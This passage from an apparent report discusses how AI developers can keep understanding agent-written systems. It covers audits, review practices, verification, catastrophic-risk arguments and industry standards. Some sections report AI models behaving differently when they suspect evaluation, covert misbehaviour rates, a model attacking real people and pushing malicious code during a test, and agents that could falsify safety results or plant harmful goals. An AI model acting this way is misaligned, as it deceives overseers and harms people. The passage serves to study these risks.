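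One proposal is to test understanding directly through comprehension audits. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to an oral examination at short notice. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, which is the same principle as coverage. Nobody has to explain the inside of the network beyond what the field understands. If the team fails, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

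Random audits, such as spot checks of agents' reports, find common failures more easily than rare ones. If 25% of all work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to have a 90% chance of finding one.

Bodkin and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had committed to requiring such proof of understanding, and nobody has yet tried the audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Companies may have tests that outsiders don't know about.

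### Self-ratings, gaming and cost

The easiest method is to ask people how well they understand a system, but the evidence on whether their answers are reliable is mixed. In the Rostock experiment, people who rated their understanding higher did find errors faster. But Hase and Bansal found no sign that students' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them. Wheeler cites a METR trial in which experienced developers took about 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Self-ratings are probably most useful for finding gaps. If all ten members of a team say they would hate to be on call for the same component, the company has little need to test whether they understand it.

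Any test with consequences gives people a reason to game it. Wheeler compares this to a student who passes an exam without understanding the subject. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent cramming with short notice and unscripted follow-up questions, and would forbid companies from punishing individuals for a poor result. But a failed audit can still delay a release, so the whole team has a reason to prepare its answers. Someone who spends two days studying the agent monitor before an audit may understand it better afterwards, but cramming hides the fact that nobody understood the monitor when the company approved it.

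Testing also takes time from people who have little to spare. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, excluding the work of introducing the auditors to the company's systems. That is about 52 hours per audit. The auditors would also need to be experts in the field, who are scarce.

A company that mainly wants to know its coverage can use much less staff time. At 15 minutes a test, the full set of 200 tests in the example would take 50 hours. Testing only the two people most likely to understand each component would take 40 tests, or ten hours. The company can then test others on any component where both fail.

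## Engineering practices that keep AI-built systems understandable

A company can use testing to find components that nobody understands, but developers have to change how they work with agents to prevent such gaps. Most of the practices developers recommend come from their own experience, and researchers have tested only a few so far. Tavantzis and colleagues collected dozens of these practices in their review and call for studies of whether they work.

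### Small changes with recorded reasons

Large changes exhaust a reviewer's attention. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a survey by Microsoft researchers, 47% of developers said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Sixty percent thought this had become more common since the introduction of AI, and 13% thought it had become less common.

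Developers can split a task before the agent starts and review each part before requesting the next. One developer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues never generates more than they can review in one sitting. Under that rule, someone who reviews 200 lines an hour would generate at most 200 lines for a one-hour sitting. Small changes are also easier to undo, but splitting up the work doesn't reduce the total amount of reading.

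A design record preserves the goal, constraints, rejected alternatives and evidence behind a design, which the code can't show. For a training recipe, the team might record that it lowers the learning rate after 80% of the run, that lowering it after 60% did worse in two small runs, and that nobody has tried either on a large model. The developer should write the record before or during the work, because an agent asked for the reasons afterwards may invent them.

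The evidence for these practices is mostly opinion. The Microsoft researchers asked developers to pick the two most helpful practices they had used or seen. The most common choice was having authors review their own work before submitting it (27%), followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%). Only 11% picked blocking oversized changes, but far fewer developers had used or seen that practice. Among those who had, roughly three-fifths put it in their top two, almost the same share as for self-review among developers who had used or seen it.

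One developer interviewed for the study found that agents followed old recorded decisions more strictly than anyone had intended. A record should therefore make clear which decisions are firm and which were only convenient at the time.

### Written specifications and modular boundaries

Writing a specification first forces the developer to think about some of the decisions that a short request would leave to the agent. The specification describes what a component must do, what it must never do, and how it should handle edge cases.

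Osmani doubts that people can review the specification instead of the code. Two engineers who follow the same specification will write programs that behave differently in many ways, and a specification detailed enough to prevent this is more or less the program. New requirements also emerge during the work. This is a good objection to writing a specification once and then ignoring the code, but a team can update the specification whenever it discovers a decision that the specification left open.

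Modular boundaries reduce how much each person has to read. The team divides the system into modules and gives each one an interface, which describes what goes in, what comes out and what other modules may rely on. Some developers write the interfaces themselves and let AI write the code behind them. If a data filter has 4,000 lines behind a 40-line interface, a colleague can read the interface in 12 minutes, while the whole filter would take 20 hours. Somebody still has to understand the code behind the interface well enough to repair it, which is easier if the team chose a readable form, as Google did with its scheduling rule.

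An interface protects people only if its description states the requirements that matter. In the search-page example, an interface specified as returning "matching documents" would have allowed the agent to show stored results to someone who had lost access. The mistake would have been easier to see if the specification had said "documents the user may read now". The argument for boundaries in agent-written systems is based on long experience with older software and on developers' opinions.

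### Explainers, quizzes and interactive models

In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) argues that people need to understand code to participate in a project, not just to verify it. Agents are getting better at checking their own work, but a developer without a good mental model of the system will struggle to come up with new ideas for it. Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, therefore has agents teach him what they have built.

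When an agent finishes a change, it writes an explainer that starts with background on the existing system, then gives the main idea of the change, sometimes with a figure the reader can manipulate. The code comes last, in an order that makes sense to a reader, with prose between the extracts. Litt reads the explainer before the ordinary list of changes.

The explainer ends with a five-question quiz. Litt doesn't send code to colleagues until he can pass the quiz, and he follows the same rule when reviewing theirs. The quiz is meant to stop agents from working faster than he can understand, and to show him when he only thinks he understood what he read.

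Litt also has agents build small interactive models, which he calls micro-worlds. When Claude wrote a script to move his website to an unfamiliar framework, he could tell only that it looked about right. He then had Claude build a control panel that let him run the move one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. He says he learned about as much this way as he would have by doing the work by hand, and much faster. An AI company could build something similar for its data pipeline, so a researcher could send one document through each filter and watch what happens to it.

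Litt reports no measurements, but explainers have some experimental support. The *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot in their editor. The figures don't show how much the programmers remembered later.

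AI explanations can be wrong, and a quiz written by the same agent may leave out the same things. In the search-page example, the quiz might cover how long the program stores results but not who can see them. A colleague, or a second model with access to the full record, should write some of the questions.

### Explaining a change before it merges

Under a stricter rule, a change can't join the shared code until a named person explains, without asking the agent, why it works, how it could fail and why they chose this approach. The rule addresses authors' inability to explain their changes, which 49% of developers in the Microsoft survey said had become more common and 26% said had become less common.

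The open-source compiler project LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but they must read all AI-generated code before asking for a review, take full responsibility for it and be able to answer questions about it. According to the technology news site DevClass, they must answer without going back to the AI.

Many other projects have rules that require human involvement, which can mean much less than being able to explain the code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 83.3% of AI policies in popular open-source projects permit or encourage AI-written code, and 67.3% require a high level of human involvement. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found in a separate count that 74% explicitly require human involvement, but it also found many vague terms, such as "significant" in rules about disclosing AI use.

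The best evidence for such a rule comes from *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, in which Sreecharan Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 78 novices to three groups of 26. They had up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. One group worked without AI, another used it freely, and the third could use it but had to explain each substantial piece of generated code before adding it. A second AI model graded the explanations from one to five and generated guiding questions for any scoring below three.

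The researchers then switched off the AI and introduced a fault into each program. The page showed that a student had enrolled in a course, but the course vanished when the student reloaded it. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the fault.

| | No AI | Free use of AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Score for the working program | 65% | 92% | 89% |
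| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Having to explain the code raised the repair rate by 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 14 to 63). People who had to explain the code took about a third longer to build the program, but were still much faster than people working by hand.

The effect may be smaller for other faults, because the prompt asked participants how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the information the program keeps), and the planted fault was in that handling. These participants also had more time with the code, and Sankaranarayanan can't rule out that the delay itself helped. The test came straight after building. The participants were also novices, so experienced developers might benefit less.

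The rule is also hard to enforce in writing, because an author can pass the reviewer's questions to an agent and paste in the answers. This would be harder to do in a short conversation. One reviewer interviewed for the Microsoft study described in effect coaching the author's AI, with the author as a go-between.

### Work reserved for people

Explaining code still gives people less practice than writing it, so some teams reserve parts of the work for people. One source reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues recommends particularly strong human ownership of logins, payments, data deletion and database changes. An AI company might have people write the monitor that tracks its agents and the code that scores safety tests. Agents could then check that code for mistakes.

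Work reserved for people can also train newcomers. DevClass reports that LLVM forbids AI on the simple tasks it labels "good first issues" because they are opportunities to learn. Anthropic's Claude Code has a learning mode that leaves small, important pieces of a program for the developer to write, but *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that nobody has evaluated whether this closes the gap in understanding.

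The study by Oertel and colleagues indirectly supports this practice. Some participants learned from their own programming mistakes, which they could not have done if an agent had made and corrected all the mistakes.

Experienced developers can also work without AI regularly, for example by fixing old bugs one afternoon every two weeks, in a different component each time. Air accident investigators recommended similar practice in manual flying after the crash of Air France flight 447. The case for developers doing this rests on opinion, but a team could test it by comparing its results on debugging drills before and after adopting the practice. Some developers also recommend retyping the agent's suggestions by hand to build a mental model of the code. That seems less promising, because people who retyped AI code in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned no more than those who pasted it.

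### Training models to write checkable solutions

People can also train models to write more clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

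Kirchner and colleagues then set two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. For example, one problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75 instead of 45.

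Each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions that include the tricks from earlier rounds. If v(x, z) is the verifier's score for solution z to problem x, the ideal result is that for every problem:

- the helpful prover's solution z is correct, and v(x, z) = 1
- every wrong solution z′ that a sneaky prover could write has v(x, z′) = 0

Real models only approximate this. After several rounds, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the original model's, and more of the solutions were correct. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two models' accuracies as 60% and 80%.

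Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver to get correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model could check them, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained by a method similar to the original one. That model could not reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score.

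The loss of accuracy had almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translator may also write a valid argument that can be used to check the answer but doesn't show how the solver reached it. Both methods need training problems with known answers, which are rare for questions such as which experiment to run next.

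### Formal verification

Formal verification, the proof-checking method that the language Djinnlang uses, lets people rely on code they have not read. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) calls having AI write formally verified code "vericoding". *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) explains that if the checking program is sound, code that passes the check meets its specification.

The specification may still be wrong. Suppose a team wants to remove exact duplicates from its training documents, and specifies that:

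- every document in the output comes from the input
- no two documents in the output have the same text

A program that deletes everything satisfies both conditions, and an agent could prove it. The team needs a third condition, that every text in the input still appears in the output.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) defines a specification as faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal request allows. Software can check that a specification is properly written, but *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that this doesn't show it matches what the user wants. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research showing that specifications accepted by a verifier are often wrong in meaning, and that running them on examples catches errors that AI judges miss.

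*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that validating specifications is the central difficulty, because only the user can say whether one is correct. People should therefore test a specification on concrete cases, including wrong outputs that it should reject. For the duplicate remover, they could test the case where the input is two identical documents and the output is empty. This output satisfies the first two conditions, which reveals the mistake in the specification before anyone relies on the proof.

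### One change from request to merge

The following example combines several of these practices. The change and all the figures are invented, except for the code-reading speed of 200 lines an hour.

An engineer asks an agent to speed up the duplicate remover. The agent writes 500 lines that find and remove duplicates, along with a proof that those lines meet the three conditions. It also writes 100 lines that read and write files, and the proof doesn't cover those lines.

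| Step | Human minutes |
|---|---|
| The engineer records the goal, constraints and reasons | 10 |
| The engineer writes the three conditions and tries them on examples | 25 |
| The agent writes the code and proof, and software checks the proof | 0 |
| The engineer reads an explainer and takes a quiz | 15 |
| The engineer reads the 100 lines that the proof doesn't cover | 30 |
| The engineer explains the change to a reviewer (15 minutes each) | 30 |
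| They correct the specification, and the agent revises the code and proof | 10 |
| Total | 120 |

During the explanation, the reviewer asks which copy the program keeps when two websites published the same text on different dates. The engineer doesn't know, so they check and find that the old program kept the earliest copy, while the new one keeps whichever it reaches first. A later step discards everything published after a certain date. If the new program kept a recent copy of an old article, that step would remove the article from the training data.

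The proof was valid, since the program met all three conditions. The engineer added a fourth, that the program must keep a copy with the earliest date. Finding this missing condition depended on a reviewer who knew about the later step. If the original developers had recorded why they kept the earliest copy, the engineer could have included the condition from the start.

Two people would have needed six hours in total to read all 600 lines, so these practices took a third of the time. But a team that adds 8,000 lines a week would have about 13 changes of this size and spend nearly 27 hours on them. If it has only ten hours a week for review, it has to choose which changes to handle this way.

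### Speed and competition

Whether a practice is worth the time it takes depends largely on how often people will have to work without AI. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, explaining the code took about 16 extra minutes and raised the chance of a successful repair by 38 percentage points. If every program later needed a repair without AI, explaining the code would save time overall as long as a failed repair led to more than about 43 minutes of lost time. If only one program in ten needed such a repair, a failure would have to lead to more than seven hours of lost time. A company that expects agents to make all its repairs would see little reason to spend the extra time.

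Companies have made very different choices about human code review. The Microsoft researchers quote an instruction from the software company StrongDM to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Amazon, according to *Vibe Coding*, introduced a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two-person review and formal documentation for changes to about 335 critical systems. Haldar's comparison with financial leverage suggests that both approaches could be sensible for different kinds of software.

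Having AI do more of the reviewing could save time, and Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer. But in the Microsoft survey, developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

Competition probably threatens some practices more than others. Specifications, interfaces and design records also help AI agents, so a company has a commercial reason to maintain them. If Kim and Lee's result holds for frontier models, a company would also find it easier to keep requiring checkable solutions, because it would spend more on computing but lose almost no accuracy.

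Work reserved for people and regular practice without AI are more vulnerable because they take up staff time every week but help only when agents fail in a way they can't repair themselves. Managers can easily cut them when a competitor is ahead, and 42% of developers in the Microsoft survey already felt more pressure to review quickly than before AI, while 13% felt less. A company could limit the staff time needed by reserving only a few critical components. It could also keep up these practices more easily if its competitors had to do the same. An AI company can't impose rules on its rivals the way an open-source project can on its contributors, so a common requirement would have to come from an agreement, customers or regulators.

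## Whether lost understanding raises catastrophic risk, and how much understanding is enough

A rule that slowed down every AI company would be easier to justify if lost understanding could contribute to a catastrophe, not just to expensive repairs. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls an AI system's capabilities catastrophic if they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. No AI system has done anything close to this, so the case that lost understanding raises catastrophic risk rests on argument and indirect evidence.

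### The argument in four premises

The argument that lost understanding makes a catastrophe more likely goes as follows:

1. Finding a dangerous flaw in an AI system depends partly on knowing how its developers made it.
2. Automating AI research leaves people with less of that knowledge.
3. A flaw in one AI system can pass to the systems it helps to build.
4. Faster research leaves people less time to correct a flaw before it does serious harm.

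If all four premises are true, a company that automates its research is more likely to miss a dangerous flaw until it is too late. The premises don't show how often such flaws arise.

Participants at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe shared the worries about understanding and time. They thought people could in principle closely oversee AI systems that do research, but that human researchers already found it hard to fully understand what AI systems produced, and that competition would push companies to review less.

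Clymer and colleagues list several ways that agents with goals of their own could introduce a flaw. An agent could plant harmful goals in the training data it writes, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report another model's bad behaviour when asked to grade it. Flaws can also be accidental, as when Google mistakenly penalised a model's written reasoning.

An anecdote from the same workshop shows how a flaw in one AI model could pass to its successor. An employee of a frontier AI company had used AI tools to generate about a thousand practice tasks for training future models. Spending ten minutes checking each task would take more than four working weeks.

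Reading the data might not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write lists containing only numbers, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model also came to prefer owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so the danger is greatest when a company trains a new version of a model on the output of an older version.

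An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and its developers can check for it four times before it does irreversible harm. If each check has a 50% chance of success, they miss the flaw 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If they understand the model less well and each check succeeds only 30% of the time, they miss it 24% of the time. If faster research also leaves time for only two checks, they miss it 49% of the time.

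The calculation treats the checks as independent, but a test that misses a flaw once will often miss it again for the same reason. The overall risk also depends on how often dangerous flaws arise. If one model in 10,000 had such a flaw, then even in the worst case here, about one model in 20,000 would cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how common these flaws are, and much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk is about that rate.

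In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route to catastrophe that requires neither sabotage nor a sudden jump in AI ability. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose the power to correct them. Lost understanding would make this worse, because citizens can't easily challenge a rule that no official can explain. But the main cause in this account is the loss of bargaining power, which could happen even if people understood the systems perfectly well.

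### How much of the research people could read

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much of AI researchers' output people could read. Lermen assumes 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, for a total of about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read roughly 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of the output. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, and the number of AI researchers grows with it, the same thousand people could read about one-millionth of the output after four years.

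The starting numbers are high, but the conclusion holds with lower ones. If only 1,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would still produce nearly 40 times what 1,000 people could read.

People don't need to read all of the text, just as a laboratory director doesn't need to read every line of every notebook. Much of it would record failed attempts and routine checks. People who read a random ten-thousandth of it could still estimate how common a frequent problem is, but they would almost certainly miss a single act of sabotage.

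A company would need AI systems to read and summarise the rest of the output. Lermen points out that this requires a trustworthy AI overseer, which alignment research is still trying to build. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully after the first few rounds of good results, as operators of other automated systems do.

### Testing behaviour instead

Perhaps developers can rely on a model that behaves well in enough tests without knowing why it does, much as doctors rely on trials to prescribe drugs such as metformin without fully knowing how they work.

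Unlike a drug in a trial, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a study of how easily people can monitor frontier models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

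That figure doesn't show that awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a more direct measure from Anthropic. In 43% of audit transcripts for the same model, Anthropic's analysis linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse. An AI judge assigned the scores, so this evidence about whether people can trust a model depends partly on trusting another model.

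An experiment on OpenAI models, described in the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier*, estimated how test awareness affects covert misbehaviour. When researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such signs, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The models therefore looked safer in tests than they would have if they had not suspected they were being tested.

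A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulations of the incident and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

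Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may have recognised that it was being tested. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from improved training or from awareness of being tested. In separate tests, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research. AISI called this encouraging, but could not rule out that the models had recognised the tests.

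Knowing how developers trained a model helps people interpret its test results. If a model mentions shortcuts less often, it may be taking fewer of them, or training may have penalised it for mentioning them. Similarly, drug regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, but they require manufacturers to document and control production, because a trial of one pill provides little evidence about a pill with different contents.

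Behavioural tests are still the best available evidence on many questions, and a failed test is important information about a model. AISI thinks monitoring also remains useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. That makes it riskier to rely on tests alone.

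### Networks were already opaque

Nobody could explain how frontier models worked internally even when people wrote all the code, and no catastrophe followed. The risk of catastrophe might therefore not rise much if people also stopped understanding the code.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, which people could understand if they had the time and skill, from systems that are opaque in principle. Even the developers of a system that is opaque in principle may be unable to tell which parts of its behaviour come from their instructions and which it learned from data.

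People can in principle understand a training program, even if it is too complex to follow in practice, whereas a large network may be impossible to understand even in principle. A company that loses track of its training code therefore gives up understanding it could have kept. It also loses its knowledge of how the model was made, which is its main substitute for understanding the network. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak reassurance, because earlier models were much less capable and developers knew more about how those models were made.

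The objection would be stronger if interpretability advanced enough for people to find dangerous goals by inspecting a network directly. They could then find a flaw without knowing where it came from, but they would still need to know that to stop the next model from acquiring it.

### AI that helps people understand

The tools that produce unread code can also help people read it. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic publication in which new data scientists give Claude Code their entire codebase, and it explains how the data pipelines depend on one another so that they can become productive quickly. Anthropic's security engineers also use it to trace faults during incidents. They used to spend 10 to 15 minutes scanning code by hand, and now resolve problems three times as fast.

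A newcomer with this kind of AI help may understand more of the codebase after a week than newcomers used to after a month. Companies could also have AI search old code for forgotten dangers, a task people rarely had time for. Automation doesn't have to reduce understanding, so the premise that it does is a prediction about how companies will use it.

The evidence so far mildly supports that prediction. In experiments, people who questioned the AI until they understood its code did well, but few chose to work that way. Anthropic's examples also measure speed and productivity, and an engineer can fix a fault quickly without learning much about the system. If AI doubled the amount each person understood but output rose eightfold, the share they understood would still fall.

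AI systems might instead understand the research on people's behalf. If a company had an AI overseer it had good reason to trust, people would need to know much less themselves. Clymer and colleagues allow for this, but say developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without "a compelling justification" for trusting them. That justification would be hard to provide if the only people who could check the overseer had already stopped following the research.

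### Whether there will be time to adapt

People can recover from a loss of understanding if the world changes slowly enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will change it slowly, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as organisations learned to use them. On this view, institutions will have time to notice problems and respond.

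Lermen expects much faster change. If C is the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and progress is proportional to that ability, then:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ

Here C₀ is the starting ability and k is the growth rate. This equation gives exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, (ln 2)/k. Doubling times would keep shrinking only if the rate of progress rose faster than in proportion to ability, which is a stronger assumption.

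Even steady growth could be too fast for careful study. Lermen estimates that the computing power available to AI companies doubles every seven months, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these trends double "effective compute" about every 3.7 months. By the time someone had spent a year studying a model, the companies would have about nine times as much effective compute. However, nine times the effective compute doesn't make a model nine times as capable, and the simple equation ignores bottlenecks such as slow experiments and limited data.

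Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could develop. In an "explosion", AI does more and more of the research, progress keeps accelerating, and human understanding of the research falls towards zero. In a "fizzle", AI takes over the work but its abilities level off early. People might then understand little of the research, but they would have more time to catch up.

In the other two, people stay closely involved. One uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process speeds up by:

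1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes only 3.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, research could go at most five times as fast, because people would still do the other 20%. In the "expanding pie" version, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

Toner and colleagues conclude that evidence may not show which version is right before one of them happens. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. This could be the beginning of an explosion or a one-off gain that human bottlenecks will soon limit.

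Slow change in society would also be less reassuring if the danger arose inside an AI company. A company could use a model for research long before releasing it, and Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the British and American government institutes tested models only before outside release. But an AI system that excels at AI research might still need a lot of new data and practice to do anything dangerous in other fields. Workshop participants also disagreed about whether it would. If it did, the delay would give governments time to act.

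### How AI researchers divide

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were in academia. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

Of the 25 researchers, 17 raised what Field and colleagues call adaptation lag, the fear that AI development will outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Eighteen thought automation would amplify other AI risks. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth, mostly because of technical limits such as a shortage of computing power. But 20 considered the risk severe, so at least 11 must have held both views. Many researchers evidently don't think the danger depends on explosive growth.

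The main division was between researchers at frontier companies, most of whom saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, and academics, who more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers agreed that people who believe in this path are more likely to join them.

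One company researcher expected gradual, visible change and disliked treating self-improvement as something that will suddenly start one day. But the same researcher said a major milestone would be "if we can't understand how the model works at all", so a person can expect gradual progress and still consider a loss of understanding important.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is not a reliable measure of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those worried about the subject may have been more willing to talk. The team recruited seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Douglas and Krueger had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The interviews took place before the rapid advances of 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

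Participants disagreed about fixed limits, or "red lines", for automated research, but almost all favoured more transparency. Half of the 20 who gave a clear expectation thought companies would keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Outsiders would then depend even more on what the companies' own staff understood.

### A minimum for AI developers

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers "thoroughly understand the safety-critical details" of how they train their AI systems, test them and establish that they are safe. This standard, which requires much less than understanding everything, came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts from universities, companies, civil society and government.

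These details include the training process, the design of safeguards, and the experiments that measure risk. Suppose a company tests whether a model will help someone make a weapon. Under this standard, people at the company should know how the questions were chosen, what counted as a refusal, and whether anything in training could have taught the model to recognise the test. They would not need to understand the code that displays the results. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should fully understand these details, not just know them as facts.

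Developers should meet the standard by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. The proposal defines this as the point when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. The median respondent to OpenAI's survey would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team for access to agents, which is close to that threshold and suggests that the deadline is near or has already passed at some companies.

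By the same point, developers should be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission. The other two recommendations are to tell governments quickly about catastrophic risks and to protect the software from theft. Developers should meet both before agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with limited computing power and the help of only a handful of people. Clymer and colleagues warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

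The proposal is clearer about when developers need to understand these details than about how to tell whether they do. The indicators it suggests, such as the amount of code agents write, track how much work AI has taken over. Comprehension audits could measure whether developers understand the details.

### What aviation and banking ask people to explain

Other industries already decide how much people must be able to explain. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. The standard assigns each piece of software to one of five levels, based on what could happen if it failed. The requirements range from none, for software whose failure would not affect safety, to the strictest, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

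At the strictest level, developers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. If code is present but switched off, they must show that it can't start by accident. Knight Capital could not have shown this for Power Peg. Someone other than the author must also verify much of the work.

The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a program opens a valve only when the pressure is high and a switch is on, testers need at least three cases: one with both conditions true, one with only the pressure high, and one with only the switch on.

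This gives someone a reason for every piece of critical code, but it doesn't ensure that the requirements are right. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. The software did what its designers had specified, but it was acting on false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had not classified a failure of this function as potentially catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. People therefore have to understand a system quite well just to know which parts are critical.

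Banks use models to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance asking banks to document each model in enough detail for people unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. The regulators also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made.

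The guidance allowed for models that a bank buys from a supplier and can't fully inspect. The bank had to rely more on testing the results, keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, and plan for losing access to the model. An AI company that depends on its agents to maintain its code could reasonably do the same.

Both approaches require more when a failure would do more harm, but neither requires anyone to explain everything. Tracing code to requirements works for training pipelines, safety tests and the programs that monitor agents, but not for a neural network, because no requirement corresponds to a particular parameter. The banking approach suits neural networks better, since people can state the assumptions behind a model and compare its predictions with what happens, even when they can't explain its inner workings.

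### Three possible standards

These examples suggest three standards that an AI company could adopt.

| Standard | What people must be able to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Understand everything | Explain, predict and safely change every part | No large software project has achieved it |
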